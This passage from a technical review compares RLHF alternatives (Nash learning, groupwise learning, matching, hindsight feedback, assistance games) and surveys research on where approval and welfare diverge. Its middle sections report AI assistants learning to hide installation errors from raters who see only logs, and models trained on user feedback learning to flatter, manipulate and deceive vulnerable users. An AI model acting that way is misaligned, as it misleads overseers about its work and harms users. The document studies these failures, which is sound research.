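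In the three-response construction, Nash learning picks a, because a beats b when users compare them directly. In the example with A and B, like RLHF, it mistakenly always gives B, which wins 50.7% of the time. Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning does from one comparison per user.

### What Nash learning costs

The main drawback, according to the mathematical review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), is that training is harder because it has to solve a problem with two opposing players, whereas RLHF only optimises one policy. The guarantee also comes from an analysis of a single prompt with a finite list of responses. With finite data, its error term grows quickly as the rarest response becomes rarer in the comparisons. Nobody can compare every possible text, so in practice the guarantee depends on how well the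 preference model generalises.

A Nash policy is chosen to do well against the worst opponent within the limit, which makes it more pessimistic than a policy that maximises reward. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) doubt that this pessimism is always appropriate for a language model. When a model writes a summary or an email, no opponent is trying to exploit the response. Koriyama and Liang propose repeatedly replacing the current response with one drawn from the base policy, giving higher probability to responses that people prefer to the current one.

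Their analysis also suggests that the choice of method often makes little difference. If preferences follow a single reward, and the developer measures preference by the log-odds of winning, then RLHF, Nash learning and their own method all reach the same tilted policy. If preferences nearly follow a single reward, the first step of Nash learning and of their method approximately reproduces RLHF with a reward equal to each response's average advantage over the base policy's responses. The second step makes the main correction, so a developer might get most of the benefit from two rounds of training.

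Supporters of Nash learning often point to cycles, where most people prefer x to y, most prefer y to z and most prefer z to x. No scalar reward can represent a cycle, but this failure does not necessarily mean that it serves people badly. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses xyz, yzx and zxy, and each gets utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 from its first, second and third choices. Every response then has an average utility of 0.5, so every policy does equally well on average, including one trained with RLHF.

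The experimental evidence is thin. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites a summarisation task on which a Nash-trained model beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. The margin is respectable, but Nash learning trains models to win comparisons. In the example with A and B, a policy that always gave B would also beat one that always gave A head-to-head, while delivering less than half the average utility.

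### The reply: compare what the model already writes

The three-response construction relies on comparisons that consist almost entirely of c, while the base policy almost never produces c. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this strange mismatch and leave open how RLHF performs when the comparisons come from the base policy. A later paper, also co-authored by Haghtalab, answers that question largely in RLHF's favour.

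In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study RLHF with clipped rewards. They let B be an upper limit on the log-ratio between the probabilities that μ and π₀ give a response. In what they call a representative regime, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to κ·B, up to logarithmic factors. When the comparisons come from the base policy π₀, distortion is at most a constant times κ, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. So the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between μ and π₀, not from disagreement alone.

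The construction gives a very large ratio only if the base policy almost never produces c. If κ = 10 and the limit is still 1 nat, but the base policy produces c once in a million responses, RLHF and the best policy both use part of their allowance to raise c's probability, to about 9% and 8% respectively. Average utility is then 0.127 under RLHF and 0.153 under the best policy, so the ratio falls from 220 to 1.2. Even half the original ratio would require c to have a base probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁰.

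A probability that small is absurd for a kind of answer, such as a neutral reply to a political question, but ordinary for an exact string of text. If two language models' log-probabilities differ by an average of one nat per token, they differ by 200 nats over a 200-token response. A developer who trains on comparisons of another model's responses could therefore, in theory, have a very large B. Whether this hurts users depends on how the reward model generalises, which neither analysis covers.

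Developers should collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, as Ziegler and colleagues did. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that some loss is unavoidable when the distributions differ, but that it is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This avoids RLHF's worst case, but Nash learning is still better in theory. Gölz and colleagues prove a lower bound of about κ for ordinary RLHF, without clipping, and it also applies when the comparisons come from the base policy. Nash learning's bound is half that at large κ. They suggest κ ≈ 4.6 is plausible, which means that 1% of the time a user picks their worst response over their best. Nash learning's guarantee is then 2.34. Nash learning is harder to train, though, and a factor-of-two improvement in the worst case may not justify the difficulty.

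### Giving different groups different policies

Sometimes the problem is serving everyone the same policy. Suppose half of users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for B, and the other half have the reverse. Any policy that treats users alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while one that conditions on which half a user belongs to can give 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this example to motivate a method called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). The method is intended for services with user accounts, where settings, custom instructions and stored memories provide some information about each person. The developer specifies the groups in advance, and they may overlap, so one user might count as a beginner, a programmer and a French speaker.

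The developer could run Nash learning separately on each group only if the groups never overlapped, because a person in three groups can receive only one response. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would solve this, but ten groups can produce about a thousand combinations, most of them with very little data. GLHF instead keeps one distribution over responses for each group. When it samples a user, it combines the distributions of that user's groups, collects a single comparison and updates those distributions with the result.

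With enough data, no fixed policy within the KL limit beats GLHF's policy on average within any of the named groups. The proof from Nash learning therefore applies to each group separately, so every group gets at least the utility of its own best fixed policy divided by the same factor, 2.53 at κ = 5. If group membership doesn't help predict what people want, that factor is the best possible.

The guarantee is better for informative groups. It depends on the group's shortfall, which is the average utility members would get from their individual favourites minus the average they get from the group's best shared policy. With unlimited data, GLHF falls below the best shared policy by at most (1/(4ℓ) − 1) times the shortfall. At κ = 5 the multiplier is 1.53, so a group whose members nearly agree and whose shortfall is 0.02 loses at most about 0.03.

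The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to a group's share of users. The constants are not small. Even with a million users, five groups, four responses and no KL limit, the theorem allows a rival policy to win 14 percentage points more often than it loses within a group that makes up a tenth of users. This guarantee holds at 95% confidence when the learner chooses which pairs to show. The method may do much better in practice, so experiments matter more than the bound here.

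Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per respondent and used held-out ratings to measure the utility that each method delivered. On average over runs, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning, which means it received roughly 93% of the utility of its best fixed choice instead of 78%. Distortion fell in every group they evaluated. They also ran an exploratory study with six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings.

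Choosing among four coffees is very different from writing text, and neither study trained a language model. Still, the result shows that knowing a user's group can help more than changing the aggregation rule. In the example of two equal halves, knowing a user's group doubles average utility, while switching from RLHF to Nash learning improves distortion by less than 0.1 in the worst case at κ = 1.

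### Winning comparisons or matching their spread

One alternative to maximising average utility is to maximise the win rate, the probability that a user prefers the trained model's response to one from a fixed opponent. If the opponent's responses come from μ, a response's win rate is its Borda score. Gölz and colleagues note that identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, maximises this score directly, and that without a KL limit it reaches the same policy as RLHF. With a limit, the two policies can differ because the Bradley–Terry fit turns small differences between win rates near 0% or 100% into large differences in reward.

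The choice of opponent matters more. In the three-response construction at κ = 10, a beats the base policy's responses about 62% of the time and b beats them about 38%. A developer who maximised the win rate against the base policy would therefore rank a above b and avoid the exponential loss. This fits the advice from Oko and colleagues. But win rates still count every vote equally, so this method would also choose B over A in the earlier example, at any KL limit.

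*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes matching, in which the policy should reproduce the distribution of people's preferences. If 73% of people prefer the neutral answer to a political question and 27% prefer the left-leaning one, the model should give those answers 73% and 27% of the time. The paper calls the failure this is meant to prevent "preference collapse". Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, similarly object that the standard objective pushes policies towards deterministic answers, and treat alignment as learning a distribution. The objection is strongest when β is small.

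A small change to the objective produces a match. Replace the KL penalty with the policy's own entropy, and maximise

E[r(y)] − E[ln π(y)].

The algebra behind the tilted policy now gives π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), with no base policy. When two responses differ in reward by 1, the better one gets a probability of 0.73, which is also the share of comparisons it wins. In the political example, the user would get the neutral answer 73% of the time, compared with 23% under the standard objective at β = 1.

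Removing the base policy also removes the information it holds about language. Garbled strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so together they could take most of the probability even if each has a low reward. A usable version has to restrict the set of possible responses.

Whether matching is a good aim depends on why the comparisons were split. If the split is only noise in one person's choices, matching gives that person the worse answer 27% of the time for no benefit. If 73% of people firmly want the neutral answer and the rest firmly want the other, matching gives a random user their preferred answer 61% of the time. Always giving the neutral answer would satisfy 73% of users, but the other 27% would never get the answer they want. Matching gives every user their preferred answer some of the time, which some people will consider fairer even though it satisfies fewer users on average.

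Matching can also protect average utility when the vote is close. In the example with A and B, it gives A 49% of the time and has an average utility of 0.072, compared with 0.045 for always giving B. It does better because a near-tie is weak evidence of which response is worth more to users, and a policy that mixes the two gives the better one some of the time.

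## The case that approval is not welfare

Borda counts, Nash learning and matching combine people's choices in different ways, but all three treat a choice as evidence of what serves the person who made it. Critics of that premise point out that someone rating an answer usually hasn't acted on it and often can't see everything the model did, so the rating records how good the answer looks at that moment. Even a reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would be the wrong target for training. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this, because it would only make the predictions of ratings more precise.

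Suppose the authoritative-sounding bluff in the earlier example also fools the raters. Its score of 3 then correctly predicts their approval, but the user loses as much at each β as before.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from raters with a limited view. Let s be a full record of what the assistant did and what came of it, with true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′|O(s)) about which records could lie behind it. The value that the rater assigns is an average over that belief:

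G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|O(s)) · G(s′), summed over records s′.

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with G_obs in place of utility, unlimited comparisons teach the reward model G_obs instead of G, up to a scale factor and a constant. The rater's mistake about a record can go in either direction:

- overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

V(π) is the average true value under a policy π, and V_obs(π) is the average value that raters assign. Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can fail relative to a comparison policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than the comparison policy and its V_obs is higher. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than the comparison policy but its V is lower.

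"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that when RLHF goes wrong in this setting, it produces deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Suppose the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks to raters and how good it is, V_obs − V, equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that the same record always produces the same observation, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

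In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1 to the user. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also install CUDA with error messages switched off, in which case a failure is hidden and subtracts 6. The rater reads only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure.

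| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value: 50% chance of success | Value to a rater who suspects a hidden failure at 50% | True value: 10% chance of success | Value to a rater who suspects a hidden failure at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If trying CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the assistant should try it and leave any errors visible. But the rater gives a visible failure −4 and a silent log only −2. The rater can't tell whether a silent log means that the assistant stopped, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5, so it gets the average. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation.

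Overjustification occurs when the chance of success is 10%. The assistant should then stop after the drivers, but the suspicious rater reads the silent log as a probable cover-up, so RLHF selects the visible attempt, which is worth −2.5 but at least looks honest.

Sufficiently suspicious raters would remove the incentive to hide errors. In this example, that happens once the rater's suspicion exceeds 83%. A rater who knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would assign every policy its true value on average. But when the chance of success is above zero and below one in three, no level of suspicion makes RLHF select the policy of stopping, because an attempt with errors hidden sometimes visibly succeeds and otherwise looks identical to stopping.

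The KL penalty discourages hiding errors only to the extent that the base policy already avoids it. Suppose the base policy hides errors 1% of the time, and hiding them raises the rater's reward by 1. The optimised policy then hides errors 2.7% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 1, and 99.6% of the time when β is 0.1. DPO learns from the same comparisons and has the same problem.

Developers could try to model what raters believe and correct for it. Lang and colleagues did this, using the raters' exact beliefs, in four small test cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen badly. The correction produced the truly best policy in three of them. In the fourth, which has the numbers in the table's 50% case, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off, so raters' choices reveal only an average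 value for success with messages on and success with messages off. A reward that greatly overvalues success with error messages off can therefore fit the comparisons as well as the true reward does. Outside small test cases, developers would also not know the raters' beliefs, which would differ from person to person.

### Training on users' own ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

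Offline evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

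The episode shows OpenAI following users' approval and then deciding that the approval had misled it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

Williams and Carroll (2024) ran a more controlled test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, an A/B test on 1,000 people would include about 20 whom the model manipulated into giving it good ratings.

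### What flattery does to users

The tests with simulated users could not show whether real people come to harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models side with users who are in the wrong. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who is to blame. When the community had blamed the writer, the models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time on average.

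Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model set up to be flattering or not. The table shows how much flattery changed average ratings on a seven-point scale.

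| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right participants thought they were | up 2.04 (62%) | up 1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 1.45 (28%) | down 0.49 (10%) |
| Quality of the AI's responses | up 9% | up 9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model fitted to their ratings would therefore give higher scores to the responses that made them less willing to apologise.

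It is less certain that those responses made anyone worse off. Participants reported their intentions right after reading or talking, and nobody checked what they did later. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison response told people they were wrong, so the difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism.

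To separate the effects of flattery and criticism, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of what Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore be the benefit of hearing criticism, although the two teams asked different questions.

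In their main study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or to none. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with people given the neutral model, those given the flattering one consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and felt more understood. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions over the three weeks, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. That difference is small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the team had registered the measure as exploratory. The team found no significant difference in the time people spent with others or in their intellectual humility.

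When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering model. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found the same gap between quality and approval but no sign of harm. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, or gave it no such instructions. On a test of truthfulness in which a user kept pushing for a different answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the objective instructions, 59.6% with none and 8.7% with the strongly flattering ones. Yet participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

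In Naveed and Fain's two studies, 200 participants discussed policy questions and 198 got feedback on emails they had written. They found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, which another language model graded. With about 50 people per version in each study, they could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so they would probably have missed a loss as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. Neither flattering version got significantly better ratings than the model without instructions. Approval may therefore discourage candour without rewarding ever more flattery.

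### Asking for the rating after the outcome

If people misjudge an answer because they haven't seen where it leads, developers can show them the result before asking. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call their version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. To see why it should help, let a(y) be what the user does after reading response y, and let U(a, w) be how well that action turns out if the world is in state w. An ordinary rating reflects the user's forecast,

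F(y) = Σ b_y(w) · U(a(y), w), summed over states w,

where b_y is what the user believes after reading y. A rating given after a simulated outcome reflects

H(y) = Σ p(w) · U(a(y), w),

where p is the simulator's distribution over states of the world, which it forms without seeing y. A response can raise F by leading to a better decision or by making the user more optimistic. Only a better decision raises H.

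The procedure changes one step of RLHF. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A language model then simulates the outcome of that decision, and the evaluator sees the outcome before choosing between two such interactions. The developer trains the assistant on these choices as usual, with PPO or DPO.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly on shopping advice. The assistant could see a table of the products' features, while the customer had to ask about them. Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution was not listed. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010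 set had 8K, and the customer chose it. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

Training used 10,000 comparisons for each task, with a 70-billion-parameter model serving as both customer and simulator. After PPO training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, so its customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead raised average utility to 0.18.

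Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants built from Llama-3-8B using DPO. Participants rated the service after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
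| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two assistants' ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on immediate approval could not have known that one was much worse. The participants were not spending their own money, and they read answers that Liang and colleagues had generated in advance. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that approval can hide a real loss, because the task defines a good purchase independently of anyone's opinion.

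### Dependence on the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be accurate. It has no access to the assistant's response when it makes its mistakes, so the assistant cannot gain by persuading the user of a false forecast. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

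Showing evaluators simulated outcomes removes the incentive to deceive the user, but it does not make the advice good. Suppose a safe investment is worth 0.5 to a user and a risky one 0.2, but the simulator wrongly puts the risky one at 0.8. Evaluators will prefer the assistant that recommends the risky investment, and training will strengthen that recommendation, just as it would if the error were in a reward model.

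Shopping is an easy test because a table of features and prices determines the outcome. A model simulating the result of marriage advice would have to predict how two people will behave over months. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long causal chains will need more elaborate simulation. They also checked the simulated customer against 30 participants in each of 10 scenarios, and its preference matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a simulator that matched the majority only 74% of the time would match all ten about once in 20 attempts.

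Evaluators who see the outcome of one choice still can't see the outcomes of the others. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. Its racks did adjust, so the simulated outcome gave no reason to complain. Lang and colleagues' analysis applies here too, because the evaluator still can't see what would have happened with the $770 dishwasher, which the customer never heard about. Showing evaluators the facts about every product would fix this case, but it requires a simulator that has all those facts.

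### Rewards from finished tasks and whole conversations

A developer can avoid the simulator by waiting for the real outcome. The reward might be whether a program passes its tests, whether a customer returns a purchase, or how a user feels about a whole conversation once it is over. The mathematics of the standard objective extends to such rewards. At each point in a conversation with history h, the best policy gives the next reply y a probability proportional to

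π₀(y|h) · exp(Q(h, y)/β),

where Q(h, y) is the expected final reward after that reply, minus the expected cost of the KL penalties still to come. A reply that annoys the user now but prevents a mistake later can have a high Q, whereas a rating of that reply alone would count against it.

Judging a longer stretch of interaction helps only if the consequences occur within it. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings after eight rounds, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every complete conversation for three weeks. In both studies, people rated flattering models higher. Rewarding later use of the product would also favour flattery, because people were more willing to return to the flattering model.

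Checking a task's result works better when the check covers what the assistant might conceal. In the software example, testing whether CUDA runs would expose a hidden failure, but a "task completed" score computed from the log would not. In the email study by Naveed and Fain, a reward for the quality of the finished email would have been about the same for all four versions of the model. It would have removed the pressure against candour without encouraging it.

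The practical objection is that outcomes take time and vary for reasons unrelated to the assistant. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two policies takes about 16/d² people per policy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation, people rated the flattering model 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for making them feel valued. Detecting that difference would take about 30 people per group. Detecting the drop of 0.20 standard deviations in social satisfaction would take about 400 people per group and three weeks. Even then, the developer would know only that one policy did worse overall, not which of roughly ten conversations was responsible.

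Liang and colleagues' theory gives a way to estimate how long the wait might be. If a user weights each later step by a factor γ, and rewards at each step vary within a range R, then ignoring everything after N steps can distort the comparison between two courses of action by up to γ^(N+1)·R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, that limit is 1.09R after 20 steps and 0.05R after 50. If each step is a day, a developer may need weeks of data for every rating, by which time the policy that produced the answer will probably have changed. Immediate ratings appeal in large part because they are cheap enough to collect for every response.

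### Whether overriding approval is paternalistic

Defenders of approval also object on moral grounds that a developer who withholds the flattering model has decided that the people who chose it, having just tried the alternatives, don't know what is good for them. Feeling understood is also a benefit in itself. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites one user who describes validation as healing for people with severe depression or trauma. Another user warns that constant validation isolates people from friends who are trying to help them.

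The standard that replaces approval may also reflect someone else's preferences. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as the good outcome, but a person whose partner mistreats them may be right to stop apologising. They note that the human answers they compared with the models' answers, taken from Reddit and professional columnists, probably reflect American norms.

However, stated preferences do not all favour approval. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. If the same people give lower ratings to an assistant that contradicts them, a developer has to override either what they asked for or how they reacted, and following the ratings overrides what they asked for.

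Hindsight feedback answers much of the charge of paternalism, because the user still makes the judgement, but with more information. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study could see for themselves that a television without the right screen was a bad purchase. Hindsight feedback works less well when the advice has changed how the person judges the outcome. If a chatbot convinces someone that a friend was entirely to blame, that person may still approve of the advice after the friendship has ended, and training on that later rating would reward the same advice.

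## The case for leaving the user's goal open until the system acts

The objectives discussed so far all fix what counts as a good response before a user types anything, either for everyone or, with group-conditioned policies, for each group. Two proposals leave more of this open until the system acts. In an assistance game, the assistant treats the user's goal as unknown and infers it from what the user does, asking if necessary. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) suggests leaving trade-offs between criteria such as detail and simplicity out of training and applying them when the system chooses a response.

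### Helping with an unknown goal

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace assistance games to work published in 2014 and 2016. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward R(s, a, a′; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a, the assistant's action a′ and a goal θ. The person knows θ. The assistant has only a prior p(θ), a distribution over the goals that people might have. Both try to maximise

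E[Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t, a′_t; θ)], summed over time steps t,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The assistant also needs a user model, P(a | h, θ), which gives the probability that a person with goal θ does a after the history h. Each thing the person does then changes the assistant's belief b:

b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) · P(a | h, θ).

Once the developer has fixed the user model, the assistant's best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward under these beliefs.

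Like the tilted policy, the update multiplies a prior by evidence, but here the evidence accumulates. Suppose an assistant starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a user wants neutral answers to political questions, and users pick the style they want 80% of the time. Each neutral pick multiplies the odds by 4, so two raise them to 16 to 9.

### When asking beats guessing

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose 70% of people who ask this mean the 1947 film and the rest the remake. The right name is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. Having to answer a question from the assistant subtracts 0.1, and so does having to correct a wrong answer.

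| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| names Gwenn, and the conversation ends | 0.70 |
| asks which film, then answers | 0.90 |
| names Gwenn, and the user corrects it if necessary | 0.97 |
| names both actors, which costs the reader 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the first answer is final, asking is better than guessing as long as the question lowers the payoff by less than 0.3. If the user can easily correct the answer, guessing is better, because only 30% of users have to correct it.

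Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking the user a question never lowers expected reward if asking carries no penalty and the assistant's model of the user is right. For a fixed action, expected reward is an average over the user's possible goals, so it is linear in the assistant's belief about those goals. The expected reward from the best action is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. An answer may change the belief, but the average belief over the possible answers equals the belief before asking. Because of convexity, the expected reward from asking first is therefore at least as high as the expected reward from acting immediately. The gain is zero if the same action is best whatever the user replies.

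Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because labellers rate single responses, and a question alone does not yet help the user. However, a developer can fix this without an assistance game by rewarding whole conversations. The game differs in basing the reward on the user's goal instead of a rating.

### A building assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Minecraft, a block-building game. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Placing or breaking a block correctly scores 1, and doing so incorrectly scores −1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

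AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In AssistanceZero, the outcome of each move depends on the person's hidden goal and next action, so the network learns to predict both. Its prediction of the goal includes which type of block belongs at each location. The search samples the person's actions from the action prediction and averages the reward over the predicted goals.

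With the same simulated person, the best version of PPO built only 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because an assistant that doesn't yet know the goal places most blocks wrongly, so it learns to place hardly any. AssistanceZero performed just as well with the search switched off after training, so extra computation during play does not explain the difference.

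The choice of simulated person mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, who on average finished 42% of a house within five minutes. Simulated people that planned purely for reward finished about 96% in that time, while those that purely imitated the recordings finished at most 18%. The team chose a planner that uses KL-regularised search to stay close to the imitator, and it finished 44%. KL regularisation, which is also used to hold a policy near its base model, here makes a simulated user more realistic.

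They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict the builder's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as code-completion tools learn from code. The other also learned to copy an expert human assistant. The table shows average results with the chosen simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by the assistant |
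|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the copying assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

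This is good evidence that practising with a simulated person can produce an assistant that helps real people. It does not show that assistance games beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an RLHF assistant. They explain that labellers would struggle to compare single actions, such as a step left and a step up. The copying assistant was also a weak baseline, because it learned from only nine sessions of expert help.

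### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a developer could train a language model this way. The actions would be chat messages, and the goals would be written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judge knows the task, the assistant would earn no reward for fooling the simulated user. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests hidden from the user, which would encourage the assistant to look for bugs the user might miss.

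Parts of this recipe are already in use. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes several methods that train assistants by reinforcement learning over whole conversations with simulated users. Some of these methods use a language model as the judge.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the theory to language models without training them. At each turn in their question-answering test, a language model proposes five readings of the user's request and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each reading, the system simulates the user's replies to several possible questions and estimates how good its eventual answer would be. It subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks the best question only if it scores higher than answering immediately.

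The test used simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied about 44%. Without the examples, the method satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as a system that always asked.

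The benefit was less clear on ambiguous factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.495 for correctness when it answered without asking questions, 0.541 when a simple prompt told it to reason and decide whether to ask, and between 0.537 and 0.553 with the new method, depending on how long a message users would tolerate. The new method used four to eight times as many tokens as the simple prompt. Its advantage was larger with bigger models, which seldom asked questions when left to decide for themselves.

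It also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, as in the Santa example. At the highest length limit, the average fell from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6, with 1.3 corrections. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were available.

### Choosing the trade-off late

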